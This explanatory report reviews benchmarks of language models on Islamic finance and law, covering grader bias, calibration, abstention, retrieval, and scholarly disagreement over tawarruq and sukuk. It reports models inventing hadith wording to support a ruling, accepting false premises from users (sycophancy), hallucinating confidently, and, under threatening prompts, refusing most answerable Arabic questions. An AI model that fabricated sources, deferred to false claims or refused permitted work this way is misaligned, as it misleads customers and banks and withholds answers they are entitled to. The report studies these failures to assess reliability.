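In one example, Gemma 3 27B classified a permitted transaction as forbidden and supported the ruling with made-up wording for an authentic hadith (a report of what the Prophet said or did). A customer who half remembered the hadith might trust the ruling more because of the citation.

That mistake would make the customer lose a lawful deal. A bank would also want to know how many of the errors were false clearances, where the answer treats something unlawful as acceptable, but the published results don't separate the two kinds. The data probably exist, because the marking scheme has a flag for false clearances.

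Models did worst on questions where the reference answer cited no scripture, giving the right ruling about 28% of the time, compared with about 55% where it cited six or more verses or hadiths. Elbadry and colleagues suggest that questions with more citations may be easier, or more common in training data. If so, questions about recent financial products are likely to be among the hard ones, because little scripture addresses them directly.

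Model answers were also longer than the human fatwas, typically around 300 words compared with about 50. The researchers interpret the extra length as a sign of uncertainty, but they had asked the models for a detailed answer with evidence where possible, and Gemini had already trimmed the human fatwas. These results therefore don't give users a good reason to judge a model's confidence by the length of its answer.

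### Who wrote the questions and marked the answers

Each answer can earn ten points: four for the ruling and its main reason, two for conditions and exceptions, two for accuracy, one for clear Arabic and one for answering directly. A reply that gives the right ruling but omits every condition can therefore still score 8. For example, a model might answer that murabaha is permitted but leave out that the bank must own the house before reselling it. That answer could score about the same as Opus's average on the standards, yet a bank that followed it could end up with an invalid sale.

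Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers. To check its marking, two Arabic-speaking experts marked 200 of the same answers. Their marks had a correlation of 0.92 with Gemini's and typically differed by about 0.6 of a point, which is close enough to separate good answers from bad ones. Random differences also tend to cancel out over hundreds of questions, but a consistent preference for one model's style would not.

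Such a preference is a reasonable worry here because one Gemini model drafted the questions, another marked the answers, and a third got the highest marks for written answers. Elbadry and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mark the answers again. They argue that Gemini 3 Flash's score should have fallen if the first marker had favoured it, but its score on the standards rose from 9.18 to 9.76.

This only partly answers the worry, because GPT-4o gave most models higher marks. Opus's score rose much more than Gemini 3 Flash's, from 8.06 to 9.53, which cut Gemini 3 Flash's lead from 1.12 points to 0.23. The first marker may have favoured its own family, or Gemini 3 Flash's score may have had less room to rise. GPT-5 was not re-marked, so nobody knows how its score would have changed.

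Other scores changed even more. Gemma 3 27B gained over two points on the standards, while Llama 3.1 70B lost two and a half on the fatwa questions. A one-point difference between two leading models is therefore too small to justify buying one over the other. Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B differ by more than six points on the standards, which is a large gap under both markers.

Each reference answer comes from one standard or one fatwa, and many of the sources are Saudi, so a model could also lose marks for following a respectable opinion from elsewhere. Elbadry and colleagues state that their reference answers include the alternatives where scholars seriously disagree, which should reduce the penalty.

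The questions on the standards also test only recall of rules, because the drafting instructions told Gemini to keep to what the text states and not to invent scenarios. Recalling a rule is easier than applying it to new facts. Gemini 3 Flash's score of 9.16 is good evidence that it can reproduce what AAOIFI requires for possession, but it doesn't show whether the model could tell that a bank doesn't yet possess a half-built flat.

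### When the wrong answer also sounds Islamic

Multiple-choice scores depend heavily on how tempting the wrong options are. In *Right Frame, Wrong Rule*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) built a harder test by rewriting 304 of SAHM's questions on the standards as plain financial situations, without Islamic terms. They gave each question four options: the right answer in Islamic finance, the right answer in conventional finance, and a wrong version of each.

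For a late loan payment, the correct Islamic answer is a penalty that goes to charity and doesn't compound, while the correct conventional answer, under American consumer rules, is a late fee plus interest. The wrong Islamic options keep the tone and standard numbers of the correct ones but change the substance. One requires a 30% deposit and makes the customer responsible for damage before taking possession. In a murabaha house sale, the bank has to bear that risk, so a model that chose a similar option would be wrongly treating a non-compliant contract as compliant.

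Most models chose a conventional answer when the question contained no hint of religion. Opus 4.5 was the exception and chose an Islamic one 84% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user asked for a Shari'ah-compliant option, all 12 models chose Islamic answers more often, and the three strongest did so at least 98% of the time.

Among those Islamic choices, Gemini 3 Flash was wrong in 5.7%, Opus 4.5 in 7.5% and Sonnet 4.5 in 11.4%. The other nine models were wrong in 57% to 79%. Picking at random between the two Islamic options would be wrong half the time, so these nine did worse than chance. Something about the wrong options seems to have made these models more likely to choose them.

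Gemma 3 27B answered 81% of SAHM's multiple-choice fatwa questions correctly, but 57% of its Islamic choices in this test were wrong. The two tests use different questions, so part of the drop may come from the subject matter, but much of it probably comes from this test's wrong options, which experts had checked for plausibility. A vendor who advertises "80% accuracy on Islamic finance" should also show some of the wrong options its model had to reject.

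The three models specialised in Arabic still got 57% to 70% of their Islamic choices wrong. One of them, Fanar 1 9B, is from the same family as the model in Qatar's Fatwa Chat. Fatwa Chat's error rate could be much lower, because it can draw on its archive and may use a different version of the model. But Fanar 1 9B's result is a good reason for Fatwa Chat to have that archive.

Some of the weaker models may contain the right rule but fail to use it. Elbadry and colleagues examined which answer eight open models favoured at each stage of their internal processing. In six of them, the right Islamic answer was ahead at first, but the wrong one overtook it later. The researchers describe this pattern but don't claim to have found its cause. If the finding holds up, better training might help these models more than giving them more facts.

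The test design has some weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the incorrect answer options and was also one of the models tested. When the researchers had GPT-4o write new options for 50 questions, error rates changed by no more than three percentage points, which suggests that the choice of model to write them had little effect. The researchers also didn't try every order of the options, and some models favour certain positions.

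The paper came out in September 2026, but the strongest models it tested date from late 2025. There appear to be no published results on Islamic finance questions for any model released since mid-2026. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but a bank that adopts one would have to measure its error rate itself.

### Calculating zakat and contract payments

*Can LLMs Compute Zakat?*, a benchmark from 2026, tests models on calculations under AAOIFI's rules. It uses 129 templates, each a question with blanks for the numbers. Fifty templates cover zakat and 31 cover inheritance. Most of the rest cover sukuk pricing and leases, and only two cover murabaha. Filling in different numbers produces 6,450 questions in English, or 38,700 across all six languages in the benchmark.

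Each question comes with a program that checks the answer, so grading doesn't depend on another model. New numbers also make it hard for a model to answer correctly by repeating an answer from its training data.

The benchmark covered eight models. Two small models trained for mathematics, MetaMath-7B and WizardMath-7B, scored 62.4% and 61.2%, well ahead of much larger general and financial models. The average score on yes-or-no questions was 23.4%.

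The models averaged 23.4% on those yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%. If they had answered yes or no every time, reversing their answers would have scored 76.6%. More likely, the checking program rejected many replies because they were in the wrong form. For example, a model trained on maths exercises might answer "Is zakat due?" with "250". If the models guessed whenever they gave a clear yes or no, that average would mean that only about 47% of replies were clear.

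An uneven mix of questions could have the same effect. If three-quarters of the correct answers were "no" and the models nearly always answered "yes", they would score about 25%. The abstract does not make clear which explanation is right. *ShariaBench* (Togmanov, 2026) also reports yes-or-no items as the main failure in similar calculation questions, whatever the type or size of the model, but that result would fit either explanation. The distinction matters because a compliance verdict is itself a yes or a no. A programmer can fix replies in the wrong form, but a confident wrong "yes" would clear something that is not compliant.

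The small maths models' strong results also need confirmation. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues) tested seven models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about inheritance. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 got more than 90% right, while ALLaM, Fanar, Llama and Mistral got less than half. Large models can evidently solve many inheritance problems when given options to choose from. The zakat benchmark may have tested weaker large models, or large models may find exact calculation much harder than multiple choice.

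QIAS 2026, a competition on Islamic inheritance problems, has moved away from multiple choice because a model can pick the right answer without working out the shares correctly. Competing systems must identify the heirs, apply the rules and calculate each share, so the organisers can see which step a system got wrong.

Calculation mistakes were only 0.3% of the errors in SAHM, which seems to conflict with the zakat results. The share is low partly because most of SAHM's questions on Islamic law require no calculation. In its accounting questions, arithmetic mistakes made up 20% of GPT-5's errors and 5.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

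The two tests also classify mistakes differently. In the zakat benchmark, the main errors specific to Islamic finance were confusing the Islamic and Gregorian calendars, using the wrong nisab (the minimum wealth at which zakat is due), and giving heirs the wrong shares. For example, a model that applies the usual 2.5% rate to a Gregorian year multiplies correctly, but the payer gives roughly 3% too little because the Islamic year is about eleven days shorter. SAHM's reviewers would probably have classed this as a misunderstood concept. Both tests therefore suggest that models often choose the wrong calculation, even when they can do the arithmetic. If the maths models' lead is real, it suggests that models also struggle to follow several steps in order.

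Developers can have an ordinary program do the arithmetic instead of the language model. In *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a question-answering system for Islamic topics, the model extracts the user's assets, amounts and debts from her message. A program then calculates the nisab from precious-metal prices, deducts eligible debts and applies the zakat rates. A similar program divides inheritances and allows for differences between the Sunni schools of law.

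The program will calculate correctly every time, but it relies on what the model extracts. If the model enters a debt of 20,000 that the rules don't allow the user to deduct, her zakat at 2.5% will be 500 too low. Showing her the list of assets and debts before the calculation would give her a chance to notice the error.

### Advising on a whole case

The closest thing to a test of real advisory work is a master's project at the Institute of Business Administration in Karachi, now two years old. Jokhio (2024) wrote ten realistic Islamic financing scenarios, put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, and marked the replies against a Shari'ah scholar's response.

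ChatGPT and Gemini each scored 70% for identifying the compliance problem, 70% for citing a basis in Islamic law, and 50% for guidance on what to do about the problem. Meta AI scored 40%, 60% and 0% on the same measures. The test used ten scenarios, so the difference between 70% and 50% may be two cases, which could easily be luck. Meta AI's 0% for guidance is harder to attribute to luck. One person marked the answers, so there is no way to tell how much the scores depend on that person's judgement.

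Asif (2024), in a journal article that appears to report the same study, concluded that such tools could speed up routine advisory work but still needed human oversight.

In the house sale, for instance, a chatbot given both contracts might detect that the dates are in the wrong order, but the right remedy depends on the bank's board and its records as well as the general rule. Nobody seems to have repeated Jokhio's test on current models, so there is no good evidence on how much better they are at this part of the work.

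## Do language models show when they are likely to be wrong?

Language models usually don't show when they are likely to be wrong. In *IslamicLegalBench*, the best model failed to give a full and correct answer to 165 of 718 questions, based on the published scores for each task, and it declined to answer only one of them. If a model got nine answers in ten right, a bank's reviewers could work quickly with it if something flagged the wrong ones, but without such a signal they have to check every answer.

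### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers need a confidence figure for each answer. They can ask the model to state a percentage. If they have access to the model's internal probabilities, they can look up the one it assigned to its answer. Or they can ask the same question ten times and, if eight replies agree, treat that as 80% confidence.

They then group the answers by confidence, compare each group's confidence with the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about murabaha:

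| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points |

The average gap is (50 × 15 + 30 × 10 + 20 × 5) / 100, or 11.5 percentage points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error, and a perfectly calibrated model would score zero. The invented model is overconfident in the first two groups and slightly underconfident in the last. With only 20 answers in the last group, one more mistake would have closed its gap, so small tests of calibration are not very reliable.

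A model can be accurate and still do badly on this measure. One that gets 90 of the 100 right but gives every answer with 100% confidence has a calibration error of 10 points, and nothing in its replies helps a user find the ten mistakes. Training a model to get the rules of murabaha right doesn't automatically train it to give lower confidence for answers that are more likely to be wrong.

A low calibration error can mislead too. The model in the table, which was right 74 times, could have scored zero by stating 74% for every answer, which would not show which answers were more likely to be wrong. Averaging can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on equal numbers of zakat and sukuk questions, and is right on 95% of the zakat questions but only 65% of the sukuk questions. Its calibration error across both subjects is zero, but a bank that relied on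 its stated confidence for sukuk would overestimate its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

### Declining to answer

A cruder signal is abstention, where a tool declines to answer, ideally when it is likely to be wrong. Atif and colleagues quote a proverb among Muslim jurists that whoever says "I don't know" already has half of knowledge.

Abstention raises accuracy by lowering coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. If the invented model declined to answer whenever its confidence was 60%, it would answer 80 questions and get 61 right, raising its accuracy from 74% to 76%. If it answered only at 95% confidence, it would answer 50 and get 40 right, or 80%. Wrong answers would fall from 26 to 10, but the model would also withhold 34 right ones. Abstention works poorly here because the model's confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that could separate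 them perfectly would decline only the 26 questions it would have got wrong.

Ordinary accuracy tests discourage models from declining to answer. *IslamicLegalBench* cites an argument from OpenAI that language models invent things because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the model does better by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing scores −0.4 points on average, so the model does better by declining. A developer who competes on scores that don't penalise wrong answers has little reason to build a model that admits ignorance.

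### Nine models on classical law

*IslamicLegalBench*, which came out in February 2026, tested nine models, all but one from 2025, on Islamic law without letting them search any sources. A specialist in Islamic law read 38 legal texts from seven schools and wrote 271 questions with answers, which became 718 test items. The texts span about 1,200 years and cover subjects including contracts, property and family law.

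Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or refused. Two experts independently marked 140 of the harder answers and agreed reasonably well with each other (kappa = 0.73). The results below come from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples before the question.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined | False premises accepted |
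|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.65% | 21.25% | 0.09% | 17.65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.63% | 19.18% | 3.66% | 7.84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.79% | 27.53% | 0.46% | 7.84% |
| Grok-4 | 61.69% | 27.61% | 0.76% | 25.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.21% | 33.75% | 0.64% | 60.78% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.87% | 38.10% | 0.00% | 47.06% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.78% | 31.72% | 0.09% | 41.18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.72% | 59.21% | 1.28% | 86.27% |
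| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.96% | 57.44% | 0.75% | 72.55% |

The marking rules count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, along with partly correct answers that contain invented material. The published figures aren't always consistent with these rules. On one task, GPT-5 has more incorrect answers than hallucinated ones, so the hallucination rates are best read as approximate.

The overall scores give each of the 13 tasks equal weight, although one task has five questions and another has 267. If each question counted equally instead, GPT-5 would score 77%, with about 553 of the 718 right. That figure isn't obviously fairer, because even Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, got 98% on the 267-question task, which asks whether a named book discusses a certain concept. It may have scored so high because the answer was nearly always yes.

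By either count, the models declined to answer far less often than they failed. None declined more than 4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined most often, and 22 of its 27 refusals came on a single task, which asks whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion and, if so, whose. Caution seems to have helped there, as Claude hallucinated on 24% of those questions, compared with 41% for GPT-5 and 53% for DeepSeek R1. But Claude also answered fewer of them correctly than GPT-5 did (35% against 47%).

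But when asked to list legal conditions, the task that most resembles checking a contract, Claude never declined, and 47% of its answers contained hallucinations. Someone who had noticed its caution about jurists' names might reasonably, but wrongly, have taken the lack of refusals here as a sign that the answers were reliable.

### Lists of conditions and general principles

A question about salam, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later, such as next season's wheat, illustrates the difficulty with lists. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 what conditions Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, set for a valid salam, according to a manual by the eleventh-century jurist al-Quduri.

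The answer key has six conditions: the parties must know the type, variety, description and quantity of the goods, the delivery date, and the price. Claude listed full payment at the time of the contract, a precise specification, the quantity, the delivery date, the availability of the goods, and a named place of delivery. The marker accepted the first four and classed the last two as inventions.

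The key may be incomplete. Accounts of Hanafi law often include the place of delivery, at least for goods that are costly to move, so a Hanafi scholar might have marked that item differently. Even so, Claude left out the amount of the price, which is in the key.

The same model got full marks on another question from the same book, about why the law generally forbids selling one debt for another. It explained the problems of riba and gharar and correctly stated when the sale becomes permissible. Other models show the same pattern. GPT-5, for example, got 47% on lists of conditions and 78% on the reasons behind rulings, although the specialist who graded the tasks had rated the reasons as harder.

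The researchers say models do worse on lists because a list from one page of one manual has to match that page, whereas a model can discuss a principle by drawing on general patterns, in many acceptable wordings. Strict marking probably also accounts for some of the difference. If a model has a 90% chance of recalling each of six conditions, it has only about a 53% chance of recalling all six, so it can score low on lists while knowing most of the conditions. Strict marking still suits contracts, because a sale that meets only five of its six conditions is defective.

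A good explanation is therefore a poor sign that an answer is reliable. A chatbot might explain very well why a bank has to own a house before reselling it, and a reviewer could easily conclude that its list of the other conditions is complete. The *IslamicLegalBench* results suggest that models can quite often explain one condition well without being able to list them all.

### Questions that contain a mistake

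Users sometimes ask questions that assume something false. A home buyer might ask, "Since the bank may resell the house before buying it, what date should my contract have?" A good answer would correct this assumption before discussing dates. A model that accepts it is showing sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

The test's 718 items include 51 questions with false premises. Of these, 45 give the wrong school, author or period for a book (15 each), and six misstate legal conditions. One of the six asks for the "8 conditions" that Abu Hanifa set for salam. Llama 4 Maverick listed eight, then added that the exact eight should be checked against Hanafi sources. This advice sounds cautious but repeats the false number, so a user who read it would look for eight conditions.

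With few-shot prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the fewest false premises (7.84%, or four questions each), and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the most (86.27%, or 44 questions). According to the paper's abstract, six of the nine models accepted more than 40%, but the results table shows only five above that level.

Some of this is probably due to missing knowledge rather than deference. GPT-OSS-120B got only 8 of the 48 questions about authors right, including those with false premises, so it can rarely have had the information needed to identify a wrong author. Asking for each fact separately first would show how often a model accepts a premise that it would otherwise have contradicted. The result for a user is much the same either way, because these models almost never responded that they didn't know who wrote a book, although a model can do so when it lacks the answer.

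The worked examples in the prompt didn't help. On average, the models accepted the premise in 37.25% of answers without them and 40.74% with them, a difference of 16 answers out of 459. Grok-4 accounts for seven of the 16, as it accepted six premises without the examples and 13 with them. The examples may have encouraged the models to answer in the expected form without questioning the premise, but the change is small and could be partly due to chance.

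Claude's and Gemini's low rates are encouraging, and newer models may do better. But 45 of the 51 questions are about the school, author or date of a book. Rejecting a wrong date for a famous manual is different from rejecting a wrong claim about when a bank takes possession, and the other six questions are too few to show how well any model would do with claims like that.

### Confidence that follows the language

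Telling a model to be careful makes it decline to answer more often, but not necessarily on the questions it would get wrong. In an August 2025 paper, Atif and colleagues tested this with FiqhQA, a set of 120 questions about worship, alms, marriage and divorce. Each question has an answer for each of the four main Sunni schools, in Arabic and English, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. To test abstention, they used 48 pairs in each language and reported results for three models that are now old: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Arabic model Fanar.

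The basic prompt told the model to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". A stricter version added that the user would be imprisoned and fined for any mistake.

With the basic prompt, Gemini declined 90% of the Arabic questions, got about 9% right and got about 1% wrong. Without any warning, it had answered 23% of the full set of Arabic questions fully wrong and 26% fully right. The warning therefore removed nearly all the wrong answers and most of the right ones. There is also little evidence that Gemini chose well which questions to answer, because it answered only about five of the 48.

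In English, the same basic warning had much less effect. Gemini declined to answer only 20% of the questions and got about 40% wrong. GPT-4o declined none and got about 45% wrong.

Fanar's refusals seem to have depended much more on the language and wording of the prompt than on whether it could answer correctly. Under the strict prompt, it declined 84% of the Arabic questions but only 4% of their English translations, and 54% of its English answers were wrong. Its accuracy on the full set was somewhat lower in Arabic, with 28% of answers fully right compared with 37% in English, but that gap is too small to justify declining about twenty times as often. In English, it also declined fewer questions under the strict prompt than under the basic one, where it declined 25%.

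Togmanov found a related problem in how confident models are when they answer questions about Islamic finance itself. His test, ShariaBench, covers banking, Islamic insurance, zakat, investment screening, capital markets and contracts in six languages. Some of its multiple-choice questions are translated and others are native, meaning people wrote them in the language of the test. The models were overconfident on the translated questions and underconfident on the native ones. The ranking of the models also reversed between the two kinds of question.

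Togmanov interprets the models' confidence as reflecting familiarity with the language rather than knowledge of the subject. This fits his other results. Native questions were harder, especially in languages with complex word forms, where long questions sharply reduced accuracy. If accuracy fell on the native questions and the models were still underconfident, their confidence must have fallen even further than their accuracy.

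A bank in Jakarta, for example, that tests a model's calibration on questions translated from English could misjudge both the size and the direction of the model's miscalibration on questions originally written in Indonesian. Staff might then discount the model's confidence on Indonesian questions, where it would already be too low. The opposite mistake is worse. Staff used to seeing low confidence on Indonesian questions might trust the model's confidence on a translated contract, where it would be too high.

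Atif and colleagues also think that declining to answer is often the wrong response to questions about commercial transactions. Such a question may be answerable once the user supplies a missing fact, so a competent system should notice what is missing and ask for it. If a customer asks whether she may sell a car she is still paying for, saying "I don't know" is safer than guessing, but asking who owns the car under her contract is more useful than either.

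### Length and repetition as warning signs

SAHM proposes answer length as a sign of uncertainty. Length would work as a warning only if a given model's wrong answers were longer than its right ones on questions of similar difficulty. SAHM's comparison of models with human scholars can't show whether they are.

A very long answer may mean that the model went off track or that the question needed a long answer, and length alone doesn't show which. The examples in *IslamicLegalBench* favour longer answers, if anything, since Claude's long step-by-step discussion of selling debt for debt was correct and its short list of salam conditions was not. But *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which longer reasoning didn't reliably tie answers to evidence and sometimes increased overconfident mistakes.

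Asking the same question several times is more promising in principle. If a model permits a contract in five replies and forbids it in the other five, at least half of the replies are wrong under any one standard, and a reviewer knows to look closer. Agreement is less informative, because a model that has learned a wrong rule will repeat it. In the test with Islamic-sounding wrong options, the weaker models chose those options more often than chance. If a model gave the same wrong answer ten times, the agreement would look like 100% confidence.

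A model's stated confidence has the same weakness if it comes from the same faulty knowledge. It can still be useful if someone has compared it with the model's accuracy on similar questions, in the bank's language, and adjusted for the difference. In the murabaha example, a reviewer who had seen the table would read "95%" as about 80%.

### Does retrieval improve the signal?

Retrieval helps models answer correctly, but that does not necessarily mean it helps them identify their own mistakes. Bhatia and colleagues built IslamicFaithQA, a test of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English, each with one short answer. Another model marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Inheritance law is the largest subject, at 26.4% of the questions, while finance makes up a small share.

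One study compared ordinary retrieval, which fetches five verses of the Qur'an before the model answers, with agentic retrieval, in which the model plans its own searches, reads what it finds and searches again if necessary. Qwen3-4B, a small model, started at 21.85% accuracy and reached 30.83% after extra training, 38.85% with ordinary retrieval and 48.90% with agentic retrieval. The larger Fanar-2-27B went from 48.65% to 51.50% and then 57.30%. Agentic retrieval was slower, taking Qwen about 3.5 seconds per question instead of half a second.

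Bhatia and colleagues also examined 36 questions where ordinary retrieval had failed and agentic retrieval succeeded. With ordinary retrieval, the model had not attempted an answer to 24 of them and had answered the other 12 wrongly. More searching therefore turned some refusals into right answers. But because these 36 cases were selected for ending in success, they can't show how often extra searching turned a sensible refusal into a wrong answer.

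The marking adds some uncertainty, because the marking model agreed with human judgements on 79% of a sample of 200 answers. This agreement is good enough to trust a rise from 39% to 49%, but a shift of a few points between "incorrect" and "not attempted" would be hard to interpret.

Tests of legal research software give reason for caution. *IslamicLegalBench* summarises a study by Magesh and colleagues of American tools that search legal databases before they answer. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4 without those databases hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval reduced hallucinations, but those that remained came with real-looking sources attached.

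*SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval methods, lists several ways this happens. The search may return passages that conflict, or that are on the right topic but don't settle the question. The model may overlook something in the middle of a long text. In agentic retrieval, the model may also invent a claim at an early step and use it to guide its next search, and later steps can then reinforce the mistake. A model that checks its own work may miss the mistake because the check relies on the same fallible judgement.

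The way a tool searches can make it easier to recognise when there is no answer to find. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested this on general questions, not legal ones. The researchers took 400 questions from each of three sets and deleted the passages containing the answers, so that the right response was to decline. They compared a search that includes matching by meaning with one in which the model sets explicit conditions on the words a passage must contain.

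The stricter search raised the average refusal rate from 76.7% to 82.8% and cut unsupported wrong answers from 12.8% to 8.3%. In the remaining cases, the model gave the right answer even without the evidence. The researchers think repeated failures in a strict search are a clear sign that the evidence is missing, whereas a search by meaning nearly always returns something related.

If a customer asks about a new product, a word-based search of a fatwa archive might visibly fail to find a ruling, whereas a search by meaning would return a ruling on an older product. But the word-based search would also miss some answers in the archive, because customers often ask in dialect. A service that used it would probably send its scholars more questions than necessary.

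## What counts as the right answer when scholars disagree?

When scholars disagree, a compliance verdict can be right or wrong only relative to a named board or standard. Respected bodies have ruled both ways on whether tawarruq arranged by a bank is lawful, so a test of that question would have no single correct answer to mark against. A test could instead use the question of whether a particular bank's Shari'ah committee would approve the arrangement, because the committee can supply the answer.

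### Why qualified boards reach opposite verdicts

Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, or madhhabs: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. They apply different methods to the same scriptures, so they can reach different rulings that are all valid, as *IslamicLegalBench* notes.

Scholars disagree about 'inah, a sale and buy-back. For example, a customer buys a car on credit for 11,000 and immediately sells it back to the same dealer for 10,000 in cash. The Shafi'i school, which predominates in Malaysia, traditionally judges the validity of each sale separately. The Maliki and Hanbali schools are more willing to forbid a sale that people use as a route to riba.

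Boards also differ over how to weigh a contract's form against its economic substance. In form, the customer has made two sales, each with goods, an owner and a price, but in substance she has 10,000 today and owes 11,000 later. Almost every scholar cares about both, so they usually disagree over which details make the sales real enough.

National authorities are a third source of difference. Malaysian committees apply their national council's rulings, and the State Bank of Pakistan amends the AAOIFI standards it adopts. A scholar who sits on boards in two countries could properly approve a contract in one and reject it in the other.

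### Organised tawarruq under three rulebooks

Suppose a customer needs 10,000 ringgit. Her bank buys palm oil for 10,000 and sells it to her for 11,000, payable in a year. The bank then acts as her agent, sells the oil to a trader for 10,000 and credits her account. Scholars call this organised or structured tawarruq because the bank arranges the whole sequence. In classical tawarruq, she would find a buyer for the oil herself.

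Banks advertise organised tawarruq as convenient. A 2007 conference paper, *Organised tawarruq in Islamic law*, quotes a Saudi bank's promise to help with the process "so you can get the proceeds in your account quickly".

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Essence and Types of Tawaruq (Fiqh Compliant vs Bank Structured)* (2009) permits the classical form but prohibits the organised one, on the grounds that the bank and the customer collude to exchange cash now for a larger debt later, which is riba. The collusion can be explicit, implicit or customary, so removing a clause from the contract wouldn't necessarily end it. The resolution also prohibits the inverse form, in which the bank raises cash from the customer. It recommends that banks set up funds for interest-free loans so that people who need cash have an alternative.

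AAOIFI had taken a different approach three years earlier. Its Standard 30, reproduced in IslamicMarkets' *Monetization (Tawarruq)*, permits tawarruq under detailed conditions. The seller must own a real commodity and be able to distinguish it from the seller's other goods. The customer must take possession of the commodity, physically or constructively (by controlling it without holding it), and sell it to a third party. The paperwork, the procedures and ordinary practice must all leave the customer free to keep it.

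The standard also bars the bank from selling the commodity as her agent, and from arranging for someone else to do it. The only exception is that she may appoint the bank after she has taken possession if regulations allow her to sell only through it.

The standard's appendix, also on IslamicMarkets, gives the reasons. Most jurists prohibit 'inah and permit tawarruq, although the medieval scholars Ibn Taymiyyah and Ibn al-Qayyim considered tawarruq prohibited or at least objectionable. AAOIFI agrees with the majority and calls tawarruq a way of avoiding riba. But a customer whose contracts commit her to selling immediately may never be able to receive the goods, and AAOIFI restricts the bank's role as her agent for the same reason.

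Bank Negara Malaysia's rules of December 2018, which replaced the 2015 document, permit the agency that AAOIFI bars. A bank may buy an asset, such as palm oil, from itself on the customer's behalf and then sell it to a third party for her. The agency contract must be separate from the sales, and there must be evidence that the sales happened in the proper order. Like AAOIFI's rules, the Malaysian rules protect the customer's freedom to keep the asset. She must have the right to take delivery, and no term may oblige her to resell.

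The central bank's council also approved a version for deposits, in which the bank buys an asset for the depositor and then sells it to itself. Maybank's *Issue on Wakil Transacts with Himself* records that the 2013 approval requires the bank to notify the depositor of each completed transaction.

If the parties meet all the other conditions, the three rulebooks give these verdicts:

| Who sells the palm oil, and to whom | Fiqh Academy | AAOIFI Standard 30 | Malaysia |
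|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, to a third party | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| The bank as her agent, to a third party | Prohibited | Prohibited, with one exception | Permitted |
| The customer, back to the bank | Outside the form it permits | Prohibited as 'inah | Not tawarruq, but possible under separate rules |

The separate rules in the last row come from a circular by Bank Negara Malaysia (2012), which allows 'inah (called bai' 'inah in the circular) on conditions the council set.

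"Does AAOIFI allow organised tawarruq?" is therefore a poor test question, because a yes may reflect the standard's general permission and a no may reflect its ban on agency. A better question would specify who sells the oil and whether the customer could have kept it.

The dispute affects a lot of business. Tawarruq is one of the concepts that Malaysian Islamic banks use most, according to *Issue of Bai‘ wa Salaf (Combination of Sale and Loan Contract)* (Abdul Rahim, 2025), but Qatar's scholars had discouraged it, according to Arab News' *Tawarruq resolution raises many questions*. After the academy's resolution, a scholar argued in Islamic Finance News' *Strengthen the practice, rather than prohibiting it* for better safeguards instead of a ban. The scholar acknowledged that a body of the Muslim World League had also permitted the classical form and later prohibited the organised one.

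Malaysia hasn't moved towards the academy's position since. Its rules on funding between Islamic banks, which took effect in June 2025, still include an instrument based on commodity murabaha, another name for tawarruq (Skrine, *Bank Negara issues Policy Document on Islamic Collateralised Funding*, 2024).

### A sukuk whose issuer called it unlawful

A structure can also lose its accepted status after investors have bought it. In 2013, Dana Gas, an energy company in the United Arab Emirates, issued sukuk with scholars' approval. The investors' money formally went into a mudarabah, a venture in which one side supplies capital, the other manages it, and both share the profit. Dana Gas also promised to buy the investors out at face value plus any unpaid profit. Such a promise protects investors from loss much as a loan would. In 2008, AAOIFI's Shari'ah board had objected to face-value promises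 in mudarabah sukuk.

In June 2017, Dana Gas announced that its sukuk did not comply with the Shari'ah in their existing form and were therefore unlawful under Emirati law. About $700 million was outstanding, with repayment due in a few months. The company proposed replacing the sukuk with new certificates that paid much less. It had an obvious financial interest in finding them non-compliant, but the religious objection to the buy-out promise predated the dispute.

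That November, in *Dana Gas PJSC v Dana Gas Sukuk Ltd*, Mr Justice Leggatt of the English High Court held that the promise was valid and enforceable under English law, which governed it, even assuming that the mudarabah agreement was unlawful in the Emirates. The two sides settled in 2018, apparently without a final ruling from an Emirati court on whether the sukuk complied.

The English judgment decided whether Dana Gas had to honour its promise, but not whether the sukuk complied with Shari'ah. If a tool had rated the sukuk "90% compliant" in 2013, a later ruling by the scholars who had approved the sukuk would have been evidence for or against that rating, but the judgment would not.

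In Malaysia, a court judgment cast doubt on bai' bithaman ajil, a sale with deferred payment that banks used for home finance, and Arab News reports that banks feared more defaults. The appeal court later held that these agreements were valid and binding sales, which courts must not compare to loans. Between the two rulings, a tool could have interpreted both the contract and the standard correctly and still been unable to predict reliably what a Malaysian court would enforce.

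### What "70% compliant" could mean

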